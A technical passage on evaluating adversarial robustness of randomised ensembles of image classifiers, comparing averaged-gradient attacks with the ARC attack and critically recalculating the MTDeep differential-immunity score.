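where $\lambda_i$ is the probability that member $i$ currently gives to the wrong label. PGD would take exactly the same step against a single linear classifier with the weights $\sum_i \alpha_i \lambda_i w_i$. Dbouk and Shanbhag call this the auxiliary classifier. It changes from step to step, because the $\lambda_i$ change, and it may not resemble any member of the ensemble. The system never uses it to answer a query, so a perturbation that fools it may fool no member at all.

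### Two members at right angles

In a small example of this failure, an ensemble picks member A or B with equal probability, and both classify an input correctly. Under a perturbation $\delta = (\delta_1, \delta_2)$, A outputs $0.8 - \delta_1$ and B outputs $0.8 - \delta_2$, and a negative output means the wrong label. Each member's decision boundary is therefore 0.8 from the input, and the shortest perturbations that reach the two boundaries are at right angles. The attacker may use any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of at most 1.

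| Perturbation | Output of A | Output of B | Average loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 100% |
| Averaged gradient: (0.71, 0.71) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Attack on A alone: (1, 0) | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 50% |

The averaged gradient points midway between the directions to the two members' boundaries. A perturbation of length 1 along it moves only 0.71 towards each boundary, short of the 0.8 needed, and fools neither member. If the attacker instead moves directly towards A's boundary, the system fails half the time. No attack can do better, because fooling both members would take a perturbation of length $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.8^2} = 1.13$, which exceeds the limit of 1. The correct expected accuracy on this input is therefore 50%, but the averaged-gradient attack gives an estimate of 100%.

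More steps would not help, because the midway perturbation has the highest average loss of all permitted perturbations. Nearly fooling both members gives a higher average loss than fooling one. But this depends on how confident the members are. Multiplying both outputs by ten leaves every decision the same but changes the average loss to 0.33 for the midway perturbation and 1.06 for the attack on A. PGD would then find a successful perturbation from almost any random starting point, but from the unaltered input it would still follow the midway line.

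Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack consistent if, for any input that all members classify correctly, it finds a perturbation that fools at least one member whenever such a perturbation exists. They prove that the averaged-gradient attack is inconsistent. Their counterexample has two equally likely members with opposite weights, such as outputs of $1 + \delta$ and $1 - \delta$, where the size of the perturbation $\delta$ is limited to 2. At $\delta = 0$ the two gradients cancel out and the attack never changes the input, although a step of 1.5 in either direction would fool a member. Even a tiny random displacement would stop the gradients from cancelling, so the proof shows that the attack can fail but gives little indication of how often it does.

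*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) warned that an attack on the average of several classifiers "may be arbitrarily ineffective". The averaged-gradient attack was still the standard test after that, and a prominent defence soon relied on it.

### Boosted adversarial training

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) used game theory to argue that a suitable randomised ensemble can outperform any deterministic classifier. They proposed building one with a method called boosted adversarial training. The designer takes an adversarially trained network (the robust network), perturbs the training pictures to fool it, and then trains a second network on the perturbed pictures in the ordinary way. The system picks one of the two networks at random for each query. Perturbations that fool the robust network should then fail on the second, which has learned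 to label such pictures correctly.

Pinot and colleagues drew the robust network with probability 0.8. On CIFAR-10, the pair was 55% accurate under the averaged-gradient attack with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of $8/255$, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40% and 26%. They followed the accepted advice for evaluating random defences by calculating the average over draws exactly and running the attack for 100 steps, five times as many as in training.

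Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image network. Accuracy was 45.66% for the robust network alone under PGD and 61.10% for the pair under the averaged-gradient attack. They tried a range of draw probabilities and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy under that attack, about 0.9 for the robust network. Choosing the probability this way can also favour values at which the attack misses the most failures.

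The error bounds given earlier show that 61.10% is too high. With a draw probability of 0.9, an attacker who targets only the robust network leaves the pair with an accuracy of at most

$$0.9 \times 45.66\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 51.1\%,$$

even if the other network labels every perturbed picture correctly. In fact, PGD can fool that other network on every test picture, so it deserves to be called the fragile network. The attacker can perturb each picture to fool the robust network where possible and the fragile network everywhere else. On 54.34% of the pictures, only the fragile network can then still be right, and on the remaining 45.66% only the robust network can. Accuracy is therefore at most

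$$0.9 \times 45.66\% + 0.1 \times 54.34\% = 46.5\%.$$

This conclusion holds for any draw probability, because the same reasoning limits the pair's accuracy to 50%. More generally, if one network in a pair has no robustness, the pair's robust accuracy cannot exceed the higher of 50% and the other network's robust accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested ten such pairs on CIFAR-10, across five network designs and two norms. If the fragile network in every pair had no robustness, all ten accuracies measured under the averaged-gradient attack exceeded this limit.

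The original 55% has the same problem, assuming that the robust network in that pair was about as robust as the single network that scored 42%. Attacking the robust network alone would leave the pair with at most 53.6% accuracy. If the fragile network in that pair also had no robustness, the limit would be about 45%.

The averaged-gradient attack was less effective against the robust network than a direct attack. For the pair to reach 61.10%, the robust network must have classified at least 56.8% of the perturbed pictures correctly, compared with 45.66% under a direct attack. The formula for linear members suggests why. Once a member is fooled, its $\lambda_i$ exceeds one half and approaches 1 as the member becomes more confident in the wrong label. The attack can therefore keep increasing the fragile network's confidence in a wrong label, which does not lower accuracy further, while a robust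 network that is still confident and correct has little influence on the attack's direction.

A result from 2022 fits this explanation. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, Zhang and co-authors independently broke boosted adversarial training with a version of the attack that averages the members' probabilities instead of their losses. Once a member is fooled, its probability for the correct label is already low and cannot fall much further, so that member soon stops influencing the attack. The choice of what to average can therefore matter a great deal, and the failure of one averaged attack does not show that all of them fail.

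### How ARC works

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack is called ARC, short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. It aims at the members themselves instead of their average. In the version for linear members, it starts with no perturbation and takes the members in turn, beginning with the most likely one. For member $i$ it calculates the distance $\zeta_i$ to the decision boundary and the direction $g_i$ of the shortest route there. It then adds a multiple of this direction to the current perturbation $\delta$ and rescales the result to the maximum permitted length:

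$$\hat\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\delta + \beta g_i}{\|\delta + \beta g_i\|}.$$

For the first member, $\hat\delta$ points straight at the boundary. For later members whose boundary is within reach, ARC sets

$$\beta = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon - \zeta_i}\left|\frac{y\, w_i \cdot \delta}{\|w_i\|} + \zeta_i\right| + \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a small positive number, $0.05\epsilon$ in their experiments. (The formula is for the $\ell_2$ norm; other norms need a different measure of the length of $w_i$.) This makes $\beta$ large enough for the new perturbation to fool member $i$, whatever the previous perturbation was. ARC then adds up the draw probabilities of the members that still give the right label, and keeps the new perturbation only if this expected accuracy does not rise.

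In the example with two members at right angles, ARC first tries $(1, 0)$, which fools A and halves expected accuracy. For B, the formula gives $\beta = 4.05$, and the new perturbation is $(0.24, 0.97)$. It fools B but no longer fools A, so expected accuracy is still 50%, which is the correct value.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so ARC approximates each network as linear around the current picture and repeats the procedure in small steps, 20 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on ImageNet. When there are more than two labels, it looks for the nearest boundary among all the wrong labels. It estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the raw outputs for the correct label and the wrong label by the size of that gap's gradient.

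Doing this for every label is slow when there are many. Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore consider only the four wrong labels with the highest outputs. On CIFAR-100, this cut the running time from 50 minutes to under four and changed the measured accuracy of a pair only from 17.32% to 17.45%.

ARC has been proven consistent for ensembles of linear members with two labels. For neural networks there is no such proof, only experimental evidence. But ARC supplies a permitted perturbation for each failure it finds, so anyone can check the failure without relying on the proof, by running every member on the perturbed image.

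### The results under ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag applied ARC to pairs trained by boosted adversarial training on several datasets. The table gives accuracies in per cent under $\ell_\infty$ attacks bounded by $4/255$ for ImageNet and $8/255$ for the other datasets. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The ImageNet networks are ResNet-18s, and the others are ResNet-20s.

| Dataset | Robust network alone, PGD | Robust network alone, ARC | Pair, averaged gradient | Pair, ARC |
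|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 42.36 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 18.36 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| SVHN | 53.55 | 49.01 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| ImageNet | 24.33 | 21.03 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

The averaged-gradient attack overstated the accuracy of these pairs by at least 14 to 20 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, an apparent gain of 15 points over the single network became a loss of 5.

Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the pairs are more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network. Their main comparison, however, attacks the single network with PGD and the pair with ARC, which is slightly stronger than PGD even against single networks. When ARC is used for both, the pair's loss shrinks from 5 points to 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 4.8 to 1.5 on ImageNet. This fairer comparison still shows a small loss from randomisation on both datasets.

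On SVHN, ARC overstates the pair's accuracy. Its attack leaves the pair at 52.01%, three points above the robust network under the same attack. ARC fooled the robust network on 50.99% of the pictures and the fragile network on all of them. Choosing the more damaging of these perturbations for each picture leaves the pair with an accuracy of at most 49.2% when the robust network is drawn with probability 0.9, and at most 50% at any other probability. ARC's attack on the pair therefore missed failures that attacks on the individual networks had already found.

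Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested whether a more thorough averaged-gradient attack would close the gap. On the CIFAR-10 pair, the basic attack, which starts from the unaltered picture, left an accuracy of 61.10%. Starting from a random perturbation left 62.80%, and ten random restarts left 62.95%, so both changes made the attack slightly weaker. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here the evaluator keeps the perturbation with the highest average loss, which may not be the one that fools the members most often. In the example with two members at right angles, this rule would keep the midway perturbation (loss 0.65) and discard the successful attack on A (loss 0.58). If the evaluator kept the perturbation with the lowest expected accuracy, another restart could never make the result worse.

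Even a plain PGD attack on the robust network alone lowered accuracy more than the averaged attacks did when the system drew that network with a probability between 0.8 and 1. ARC lowered accuracy more than either at every draw probability. Under ARC, accuracy was highest when the system always used the robust network rather than randomising.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for an ensemble of two classifiers, either drawing both equally often is optimal or using one of them all the time is at least as good as any mixture. A draw probability of 0.9 can therefore never be the only optimum, and a search that finds it to be suggests that the attack missed some adversarial examples.

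### Where ARC can fail

Consistency guarantees that ARC fools at least one member, but not that it finds the best perturbation, and the order in which ARC takes the members can affect the result. Suppose three linear members have draw probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, every boundary is 0.8 from the input, and the perturbation limit is again 1. The directions to the boundaries of the two less likely members are 50° apart, and the direction to the most likely member's boundary is exactly opposite the line midway between them.

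A perturbation along that midway line moves 0.91 towards both of the less likely members' boundaries, which fools both and leaves an expected accuracy of 40%. But ARC attacks the most likely member first, which lowers expected accuracy to 60%. When it then attacks either of the others, the new perturbation fools only that member. Accepting it would raise expected accuracy to 70%, so ARC rejects it. The attack ends at 60% and overstates the accuracy by 20 points. If ARC had attacked the two less likely members first, it would have found the better perturbation.

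In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag introduced ARC-R, a variant of ARC that goes through the ensemble's members in random order. They tested it on nine CIFAR-10 ensembles of four or five networks, with each network equally likely to be drawn. Measured accuracy was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points lower under ARC-R than under ARC, and 1.9 to 3.5 points lower than under the stronger of two averaged-gradient attacks. One of those attacks averaged the losses and the other the probabilities. Their results differed by less than half a point, although the choice between losses and probabilities seems to have mattered for boosted adversarial training.

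The gaps are smaller because the members of these ensembles are all fairly robust, so no fragile network diverts the attack from the others. But the true benefit of randomisation is also small, and an error of a few points can nearly double the measured benefit. Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC-R to attack the ensemble of five separately trained networks described earlier and measured an accuracy of 45.77%, 3.8 points above that of a single network. Under the averaged-gradient attack, the ensemble's accuracy was 49.31%, which would suggest a gain of 7.3 points.

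A stronger attack is not necessarily better for training. Dbouk and Shanbhag also developed BARRE, a training method that adds members one at a time and trains each on perturbations made against the whole ensemble, including the new member. Five ResNet-20s trained this way reached 47.35% accuracy under ARC-R. However, they made the training perturbations with an averaged-gradient attack. When they used ARC instead, robust accuracy was much higher on the training images but much lower on the test images. They suspect that ARC's training perturbations do not generalise well.

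*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) defines two properties that an attack on a randomised ensemble should have, effectiveness and maximality, and shows that existing attacks do not have both. It proposes an attack with guarantees for linear members with two labels, the same restricted setting as the proof for ARC.

Practical attacks are also limited in what they can guarantee. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* defines an optimal attack as one that minimises the highest accuracy among the members. It lets the attacker choose at random between several perturbations, so the problem differs somewhat from the one ARC addresses. If the number of members can grow with the size of the input, finding the optimal attack is in general NP-hard, even for linear members with two labels, so no known method solves every such case efficiently. Ensembles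 of two or three members are a much smaller problem.

The SVHN result suggests attacking each member separately, running ARC-R and an averaged-gradient attack as well, and testing every resulting perturbation on every member. For each picture, the evaluator then keeps the perturbation that gives the lowest expected accuracy. The measured accuracy can never be higher than under the strongest of these attacks alone, and it stays within the arithmetic limits that the published figures broke.

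### Standard tools and black-box attacks

The AutoAttack package has a separate mode for random classifiers, which uses the two PGD variants and averages each gradient over 20 runs of the system. This is also an averaged-gradient attack, so high accuracy under it does not show that a randomised ensemble is robust. Sampling can also miss members that are rarely drawn. If a member answers 10% of queries, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 runs will use it, and that step then ignores it. With a randomised ensemble, the attacker can avoid this error by running every member and weighting the gradients by the draw probabilities.

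RobustBench avoided the difficulty when it launched in 2020 by accepting only deterministic classifiers. This rule allowed its standard evaluation to use the same attacks for every entry, but it left randomised ensembles without a comparable public ranking.

Black-box attacks offer a partial check, because misleading gradients do not affect them directly. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences with such attacks and found that seven improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network. But the paper also cites claims that attacks that use only the returned labels to search for a decision boundary may perform poorly on randomised models, because their answers are inconsistent.

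Mahmood and colleagues instead let the attacker query the defence to label a set of pictures, train a substitute network on those labels and attack the substitute. This method works better when the labels are inconsistent, but for a randomised ensemble it may bring back the original problem. If one member answers 90% of the queries, the substitute will probably resemble that member and be useful to attack. But if several members answer equally often, the substitute may learn a blend of them, and a perturbation that fools the blend may again fool none of the members.

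## Differential immunity and how it is calculated

The averaged-gradient attack and ARC look for perturbations that most damage the ensemble as a whole. A simpler approach is to attack each member separately, record how often each attack fools each member, and reduce the resulting table to one number. Sengupta and colleagues proposed such a number, differential immunity, for MTDeep, the moving target defence that draws one member for each query. They released MTDeep as a preprint in 2017 and published it in 2019. In his 2020 doctoral thesis, *The What, When, and How of Strategic Movement in Adversarial Settings*, Sengupta calls the score the first attempt at a robustness measure for an ensemble.

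Ideally, each attack would work on only one member of an ensemble. Differential immunity is meant to measure how close an ensemble comes to this ideal.

### The definition

The attacker in MTDeep knows every member and prepares attacks against each one. For an attack $u$, let $H_u$ be the highest fooling rate across the members and $L_u$ the lowest, both in per cent. Differential immunity is

$$\delta = \min_u \frac{H_u - L_u + 1}{H_u + 1}.$$

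To calculate it, one works out the fraction for each attack in turn. The lowest fraction over all the attacks is the score.

Sengupta and colleagues put the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the numerator because a wide gap means that the choice of member matters a great deal. They use the denominator to penalise powerful attacks. An attack with rates between 70% and 90% has the same gap as one with rates between 10% and 30%, but the first scores $21/91 = 0.23$ and the second $21/31 = 0.68$.

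The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an attack fools no members. The 1 in the numerator distinguishes between attacks that fool all members equally often. Without it, the fraction would be zero whether an attack fooled each member 9% or 99% of the time. Adding it gives values of 0.10 and 0.01, so the more harmful attack gets the lower value.

The score is a worst case because it takes the minimum over attacks, and Sengupta and colleagues describe it in their conference slides as a measure of worst-case transferability. Testing another attack can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. The score is therefore an upper bound on what a more thorough evaluation would find, as is a measured robust accuracy.

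The fraction has a simpler form. Its numerator is the denominator minus the lowest fooling rate, so

$$\delta = \min_u \left(1 - \frac{L_u}{H_u + 1}\right).$$

Apart from the added 1, each attack's value is one minus the ratio of its lowest fooling rate to its highest. If an attack fools the most resistant member half as often as the most vulnerable one, its value is about 0.5. The value is exactly 1 if at least one member resists the attack completely.

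Sengupta and colleagues give the score's range as 0 to 1, but the lowest possible score is $1/101$, or about 0.01, which occurs when an attack fools every member on every picture.

The added 1 is one percentage point, so the rates have to be in per cent. Entering them as fractions between 0 and 1 would give 0.66 for the MNIST ensemble below instead of 0.29.

### Three members on MNIST

The first ensemble in the preprint combines the CNN and HRNN compared earlier with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Their accuracies on unaltered digits are 99.1%, 98.7% and 98.3%, respectively. The full table lists fooling rates in per cent for one FGSM attack per member, and the last row shows the value of each attack.

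| Member that answers | Attack made against the CNN | Attack made against the MLP | Attack made against the HRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.37 | 52.46 | 25.35 |
| MLP | 63.63 | 98.04 | 61.90 |
| HRNN | 64.28 | 75.92 | 90.35 |
| Value of the attack | 0.288 | 0.470 | 0.722 |

For the attack made against the CNN, the highest rate is 88.37 and the lowest 63.63, which gives

$$\frac{88.37 - 63.63 + 1}{88.37 + 1} = \frac{25.74}{89.37} = 0.288.$$

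This is the lowest of the three values, so the ensemble's differential immunity is 0.288, which Sengupta and colleagues report as 0.29. The attack made against the MLP has a higher peak, 98.04%, but it transfers less well to the CNN, so its value is higher. The attack made against the HRNN transfers least, fooling the CNN on only a quarter of the pictures.

### Six members on ImageNet

The second ensemble consists of six well-known ImageNet networks. Computing a separate perturbation for every picture would have taken too long on networks of this size, so Sengupta and colleagues used universal perturbations, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors introduced in 2016. A universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed once for a given network, that makes the network mislabel most pictures an attacker adds it to. The attacker therefore has six perturbations, one for each network.

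The columns of the next table give the network each perturbation was made for, and the rows give the network it was tested on. Fooling rates are percentages.

| Member that answers | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 |
| CaffeNet | 74.0 | 93.3 | 47.7 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
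| VGG-16 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 84.0 |
| Value of the attack | 0.512 | 0.536 | 0.403 | 0.506 | 0.495 | 0.465 |

The perturbation made for GoogLeNet has the lowest value. It fools GoogLeNet on 78.9% of pictures and CaffeNet, the most resistant member, on 47.7%, so the score is $1 - 47.7/79.9 = 0.403$, but Sengupta and colleagues report 0.34.

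Confusing rows with columns, an easy mistake when copying a transfer table, would not produce the reported 0.34 either. If the rows were the perturbations and the columns the networks tested on them, the lowest value would belong to VGG-16, whose perturbation would fool every other network at least 55.8% of the time, and the score would be 0.296. Sengupta reprints the same table in his thesis and again gives 0.34, so the discrepancy remains.

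The table's layout affects the calculation, even though neither reading gives the reported figure. Swapping the rows and columns leaves the highest rates on the diagonal but changes the lowest rate for each perturbation. Anyone who calculates differential immunity from someone else's table therefore needs to know whether its rows or columns list the attacks.

### Adversarially trained members

Sengupta and colleagues also trained the three MNIST networks on FGSM perturbations. They then repeated the FGSM attacks and added an iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner, which takes much longer to compute. The fooling rates, again in per cent, are far lower than before.

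| Member that answers | FGSM against the CNN | FGSM against the MLP | FGSM against the HRNN | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 5.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 20.0 |
| MLP | 4.0 | 13.0 | 36.8 | 10.0 |
| HRNN | 4.1 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 40.0 |
| Value of the attack | 0.412 | 0.843 | 0.937 | 0.756 |

The preprint gives no score for this ensemble, but the score calculated from the table is 0.41. The attack made against the CNN determines this score and is also the least harmful of the four. Its rates are so low that the added 1s noticeably raise its value, from $1.8/5.8 = 0.31$ to $2.8/6.8 = 0.41$. For the original MNIST ensemble, they raise the score only from 0.280 to 0.288.

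Small errors in the rates also matter more here. With 10,000 test pictures, a fooling rate of 4.0% has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.4 percentage points. If the MLP's true rate were 3.6%, the value of this attack would be 0.47. If it were 4.4%, the HRNN's 4.1% would become the lowest rate, and the value would fall only to 0.40.

The FGSM attack made against the HRNN fools the MLP on 36.8% of pictures but the HRNN itself on only 6.8%. The formula takes the highest rate wherever it occurs.

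The Carlini–Wagner rates are much less certain because they come from only 20 pictures, so 10%, 20% and 40% are two, four and eight pictures. One more mislabelled picture for the MLP would lower this attack's value from 0.756 to 0.634. Sengupta and colleagues also do not say which member they made the attack against. If they attacked each member separately, this column doesn't measure transfer and should not be in the calculation. Leaving it out does not change the score of 0.41.

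### Scores from more attacks

In his thesis, Sengupta tested the MNIST ensemble against nine attacks instead of three: a fast gradient attack, a PGD attack and a DeepFool attack for each member. DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary and pushes the picture just across it. He ran the same kinds of attack on a Fashion-MNIST ensemble, which classifies small pictures of clothing. He also tested a version of the MNIST ensemble whose members had ensemble adversarial training, in which each network learns from perturbations made against other networks as well as itself.

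The next table compares the scores in the thesis with scores recalculated from its fooling rates. The gain is the accuracy of switching minus that of the best single member, in percentage points, when every picture was perturbed and each system faced the worst of the listed attacks.

| Ensemble | Score in the thesis | Recalculated score | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 | 0.113 | 21.8 |
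| MNIST | 0.19 | 0.198 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet | 0.34 | 0.403 | 20.7 |
| MNIST, ensemble adversarial training | 0.78 | 0.787 | 50.3 |

Except for ImageNet, the scores match once the recalculated values are cut to two decimals without rounding.

The MNIST score is about a third lower than the 0.29 in the preprint because the fast gradient attack made against the CNN, which determines the score in both versions, now transfers better. It fools the MLP on 79.6% of pictures instead of 63.6%, and the HRNN on 72.8% instead of 64.3%. The added attacks did not cause the drop, as the six PGD and DeepFool attacks have higher values, between 0.51 and 0.99. The dataset, the three kinds of network and the norm bound were the same, so the difference probably comes from retraining the networks. If so, retraining alone can lower the score by about a third, and a single score without repeated training is weak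 evidence about a kind of ensemble.

DeepFool hardly transfers between networks. The version made against the MLP fools the MLP on 98.5% of pictures but the CNN on only 1.1%, about as often as the CNN misclassifies unaltered digits. This is unsurprising because DeepFool stops just past one network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is usually somewhere else. An evaluation that used only DeepFool would have given the MNIST ensemble a score of about 0.90.

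Ensemble adversarial training raised differential immunity from 0.198 to 0.787. The training used only fast gradient perturbations, the kind that had determined the earlier score, so some increase was to be expected. But the score also rises, from 0.51 to 0.79, when only the PGD attacks are counted. These attacks still fool the networks they were made against on 80% to 100% of pictures, while four of their six success rates against the other networks fell. Sengupta had no explanation for this and left it for future work. The evidence is also limited, because he tested PGD on only 100 pictures, which gives a rate near 50% a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points.

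Sengupta also suggests a quick way to limit the score from above, based on how often all members fail on the same picture. If an attack makes every member mislabel a share $s$ of the pictures, in per cent, then its lowest fooling rate is at least $s$. Its highest rate cannot exceed 100, so

$$\delta \le 1 - \frac{s}{101}.$$

Under the fast gradient attack made against the CNN, all three MNIST networks mislabelled the same 4,788 of about 10,000 pictures, so the score can be at most 0.53 (the thesis gives 0.51). This bound is easy to estimate from a small set of pictures, but it can be well above the actual score, which was 0.198 here.

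### Low immunity as the limit on switching

Sengupta and colleagues deliberately chose MNIST members with different architectures, but FGSM attacks still transferred well between them. They concluded that different architectures provided only weak differential immunity. Training the members on different data was not promising either. They cite earlier work by Szegedy and co-authors, in which perturbations transferred between networks trained on separate parts of the data.

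In slides about MTDeep, Sengupta and colleagues suggest that a score of 1 would be hard to reach because networks that learn the same task rely on largely the same features of the picture. Attacks work by altering the features that matter most, so a perturbation that damages them for one network is likely to damage them for the others. Sengupta and colleagues also say that switching can still help when the score is low, provided that the defender chooses the draw probabilities well.

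On ImageNet, switching between networks raised accuracy on perturbed pictures from 22.2% for the best single network to 42.9%, despite a reported differential immunity of only 0.34. The benefit levelled off as the ensemble grew, and the best probabilities for drawing a network always left at least two of the six unused. Sengupta and colleagues concluded that differential immunity was the factor limiting MTDeep's robustness. They knew of no way to build an ensemble that was both highly immune and comparably accurate, and planned to add the score to the loss function so that members could learn to be immune to each other's attacks.

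A poster for the 2019 conference states the expected relationship more directly: low transferability means high differential immunity, which means larger gains. Sengupta likewise describes the gains in his four ensembles as generally proportional to their scores. But the gains of the three low-scoring ensembles differ by only about three percentage points, and the ImageNet ensemble has the highest score of the three and the smallest gain. The trend therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth ensemble, which includes adversarial training.

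Sengupta defends the ImageNet result by pointing out that random guessing would be right about one time in ten on MNIST and far less often among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. That makes the 20.7-point gain more impressive, but it doesn't show that the score predicted the gain. None of these comparisons changes the transfer rates while keeping the dataset, the attacks and each member's robustness the same, which would be a better test.

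### Early uptake

Another chapter of Sengupta's thesis applies moving target defence to the sensors that monitor a power network and sets up optimisation problems that guarantee differential immunity for the sensor placements. This lets the designer build in the property from the start, whereas designers working with neural networks have had to train the members first and then measure how far attacks transfer between them.

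*HybridMTD*, a later defence for machine learning, describes MTDeep as the first notable work in its line of ensemble methods. It focuses on MTDeep's random choice of a network and its restriction to image datasets. It also says the ensemble has just three networks, although the ImageNet version had six. *MorphStrata* (2026), another later defence, makes more use of differential immunity, adapting the score to networks that forecast time series and reporting worst-case values for several datasets and attacks.

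## Where differential immunity misleads

An ensemble with a differential immunity of 0.9 is not necessarily harder to fool than one with 0.3, though a reader will probably assume it is. Simple arithmetic with invented fooling rates gives several counterexamples, and published measurements of two later defences, DVERGE and MorphStrata, show similar problems in real networks. The arithmetic examples are new calculations, not published criticisms of the score. The scores for DVERGE are also new, but they are calculated from published accuracies.

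### A weaker member can raise the score

Suppose an attack fools one member of a pair on 100% of pictures and the other on 50%. The pair's differential immunity is $51/101 = 0.50$. If the attack fools the members of a second pair on 10% and 8% of pictures, that pair's differential immunity is $3/11 = 0.27$. The second pair's score is little more than half the first's, even though each of its members labels at least 90% of the perturbed pictures correctly.

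This happens because an attack's value is $1 - L_u/(H_u+1)$, where $H_u$ is the highest rate and $L_u$ the lowest. When two attacks have the same gap between these rates, the denominator gives the more powerful one a lower value. But if only the most vulnerable member gets worse, $H_u$ rises while $L_u$ stays the same, so the value goes up.

A designer could even raise the score by adding a broken network. If a fourth network that mislabels every picture is added to the three MNIST members with a score of 0.288, the highest rate for each attack becomes 100%, and the values of the three attacks rise to 0.370, 0.481 and 0.749. The ensemble's score is the lowest of these, 0.370. An attacker would normally prepare an attack against the new member as well, but here leaving the picture unaltered is enough. This fools the broken network every time and the CNN on only 0.9% of pictures, so its value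 is 0.99 and the score stays at 0.370.

If the list of attacks stays the same, adding a member to an ensemble cannot lower its score, because the new member can only raise an attack's highest rate or lower its lowest one. The score can fall only if new attacks are added along with the member. Scores are therefore hard to compare between ensembles of different sizes, such as the three MNIST networks and the six ImageNet networks.

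### Members between the extremes

With more than two members, the score leaves out most of the fooling rates. If an attack fools nine out of ten members on every picture and never fools the tenth, the score is $101/101 = 1$, the highest possible. A system that picks each member equally often still gives the wrong answer to 90% of queries.

If one attack always fools nine members of a ten-member ensemble and never fools the tenth, the defender should use only the tenth. Now suppose there are ten such attacks, each of which spares a different member. Each attack has a value of 1, so the ensemble has a perfect score for differential immunity. Yet whatever the draw probabilities, at least one member answers no more than 10% of the queries. The attacker can choose the attack that spares that member and fool the ensemble on at least 90% of queries.

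Now suppose that each of the ten attacks fools one member on every picture and none of the others. The score is again 1, but when every member is equally likely to be drawn, each attack succeeds only 10% of the time. A system can therefore get a perfect score whether it fails nearly always or only rarely.

A high score guarantees that, for every attack on the list, at least one member is rarely fooled. Rearranging the formula shows that the attack fools this member on at most $101(1-\delta)$ per cent of pictures, which is 13.1% for a score of 0.87. This would be very useful if the system could recognise the attack and pick the right member, but a system that draws members at random cannot do that.

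### Weak attacks can decide the score

Differential immunity takes the minimum over attacks, which selects the attack that affects all members most evenly. That attack may do very little harm, so differential immunity is not a worst-case measure, even though taking the minimum makes it look like one.

MTDeep's adversarially trained members are a published example of this problem, although Sengupta and colleagues do not discuss it. Their score of 0.41 comes from an FGSM attack that fools no member on more than 5.8% of pictures. The Carlini–Wagner attack fools the HRNN on 40% of the pictures tested, but its value is higher, at 0.756, so it does not set the score. If a stronger version fooled the HRNN on every picture and the other two members as often as before, its value would rise to 0.90 and the score would remain 0.41. The score would also stay the same if the designers made all three members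 completely immune to the Carlini–Wagner attack.

An attack that changes nothing can set the score, because members also mislabel unaltered pictures. If every member mislabels 9% of them, the empty attack has a value of $1/10 = 0.10$. Including it in the list would limit the ensemble's score to 0.10, however well the members resist real attacks. Few evaluators would list an empty attack, but one with a very small norm bound has nearly the same effect.

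Evaluators could avoid this by counting only pictures that all members label correctly when unaltered. The empty attack would then have a value of 1 and could not lower the score. Weak attacks would still be a problem, because an attack that fools every member on 4% of the remaining pictures has a value of 0.20, below the 0.50 of an attack with rates of 100% and 50%.

### Percentages and fractions

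Entering the rates as fractions instead of percentages raises the MNIST score from 0.29 to 0.66. The added 1 is then as large as the highest possible fooling rate, so no ensemble can score below 0.5.

The choice of unit can even reverse a ranking, as it does for the two pairs from the first example:

| Fooling rates of the two members | Score from percentages | Score from fractions | Score without the added 1s |
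|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.20 |

Leaving out the added 1s would make the score the same in any unit, but it would bring back the problems with harmless attacks and equal rates that the 1s were meant to solve.

### Draw probabilities and individual pictures

Differential immunity depends only on the members and the attacks, so it does not reflect how often the system uses each member. The MNIST ensemble scores 0.29 whatever the probabilities of using each member. If the system always uses the MLP, the worst of the three attacks succeeds on 98.0% of pictures. This worst-case success rate falls to 75.5% if the system uses each member with equal probability, and to 70.8% with the probabilities that Sengupta and colleagues chose, which favour the HRNN and almost exclude the MLP.

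Switching between networks with poorly chosen probabilities can be less secure than using a single network. In the adversarially trained ensemble, the Carlini–Wagner attack fools the CNN on 20% of the test pictures, and no other listed attack fools it more often. Choosing among the three members with equal probability raises the rate to 23.3%. The difference is unreliable because the attack was run on only 20 pictures, but Sengupta and colleagues conclude more generally that equal probabilities can be less secure than a single network.

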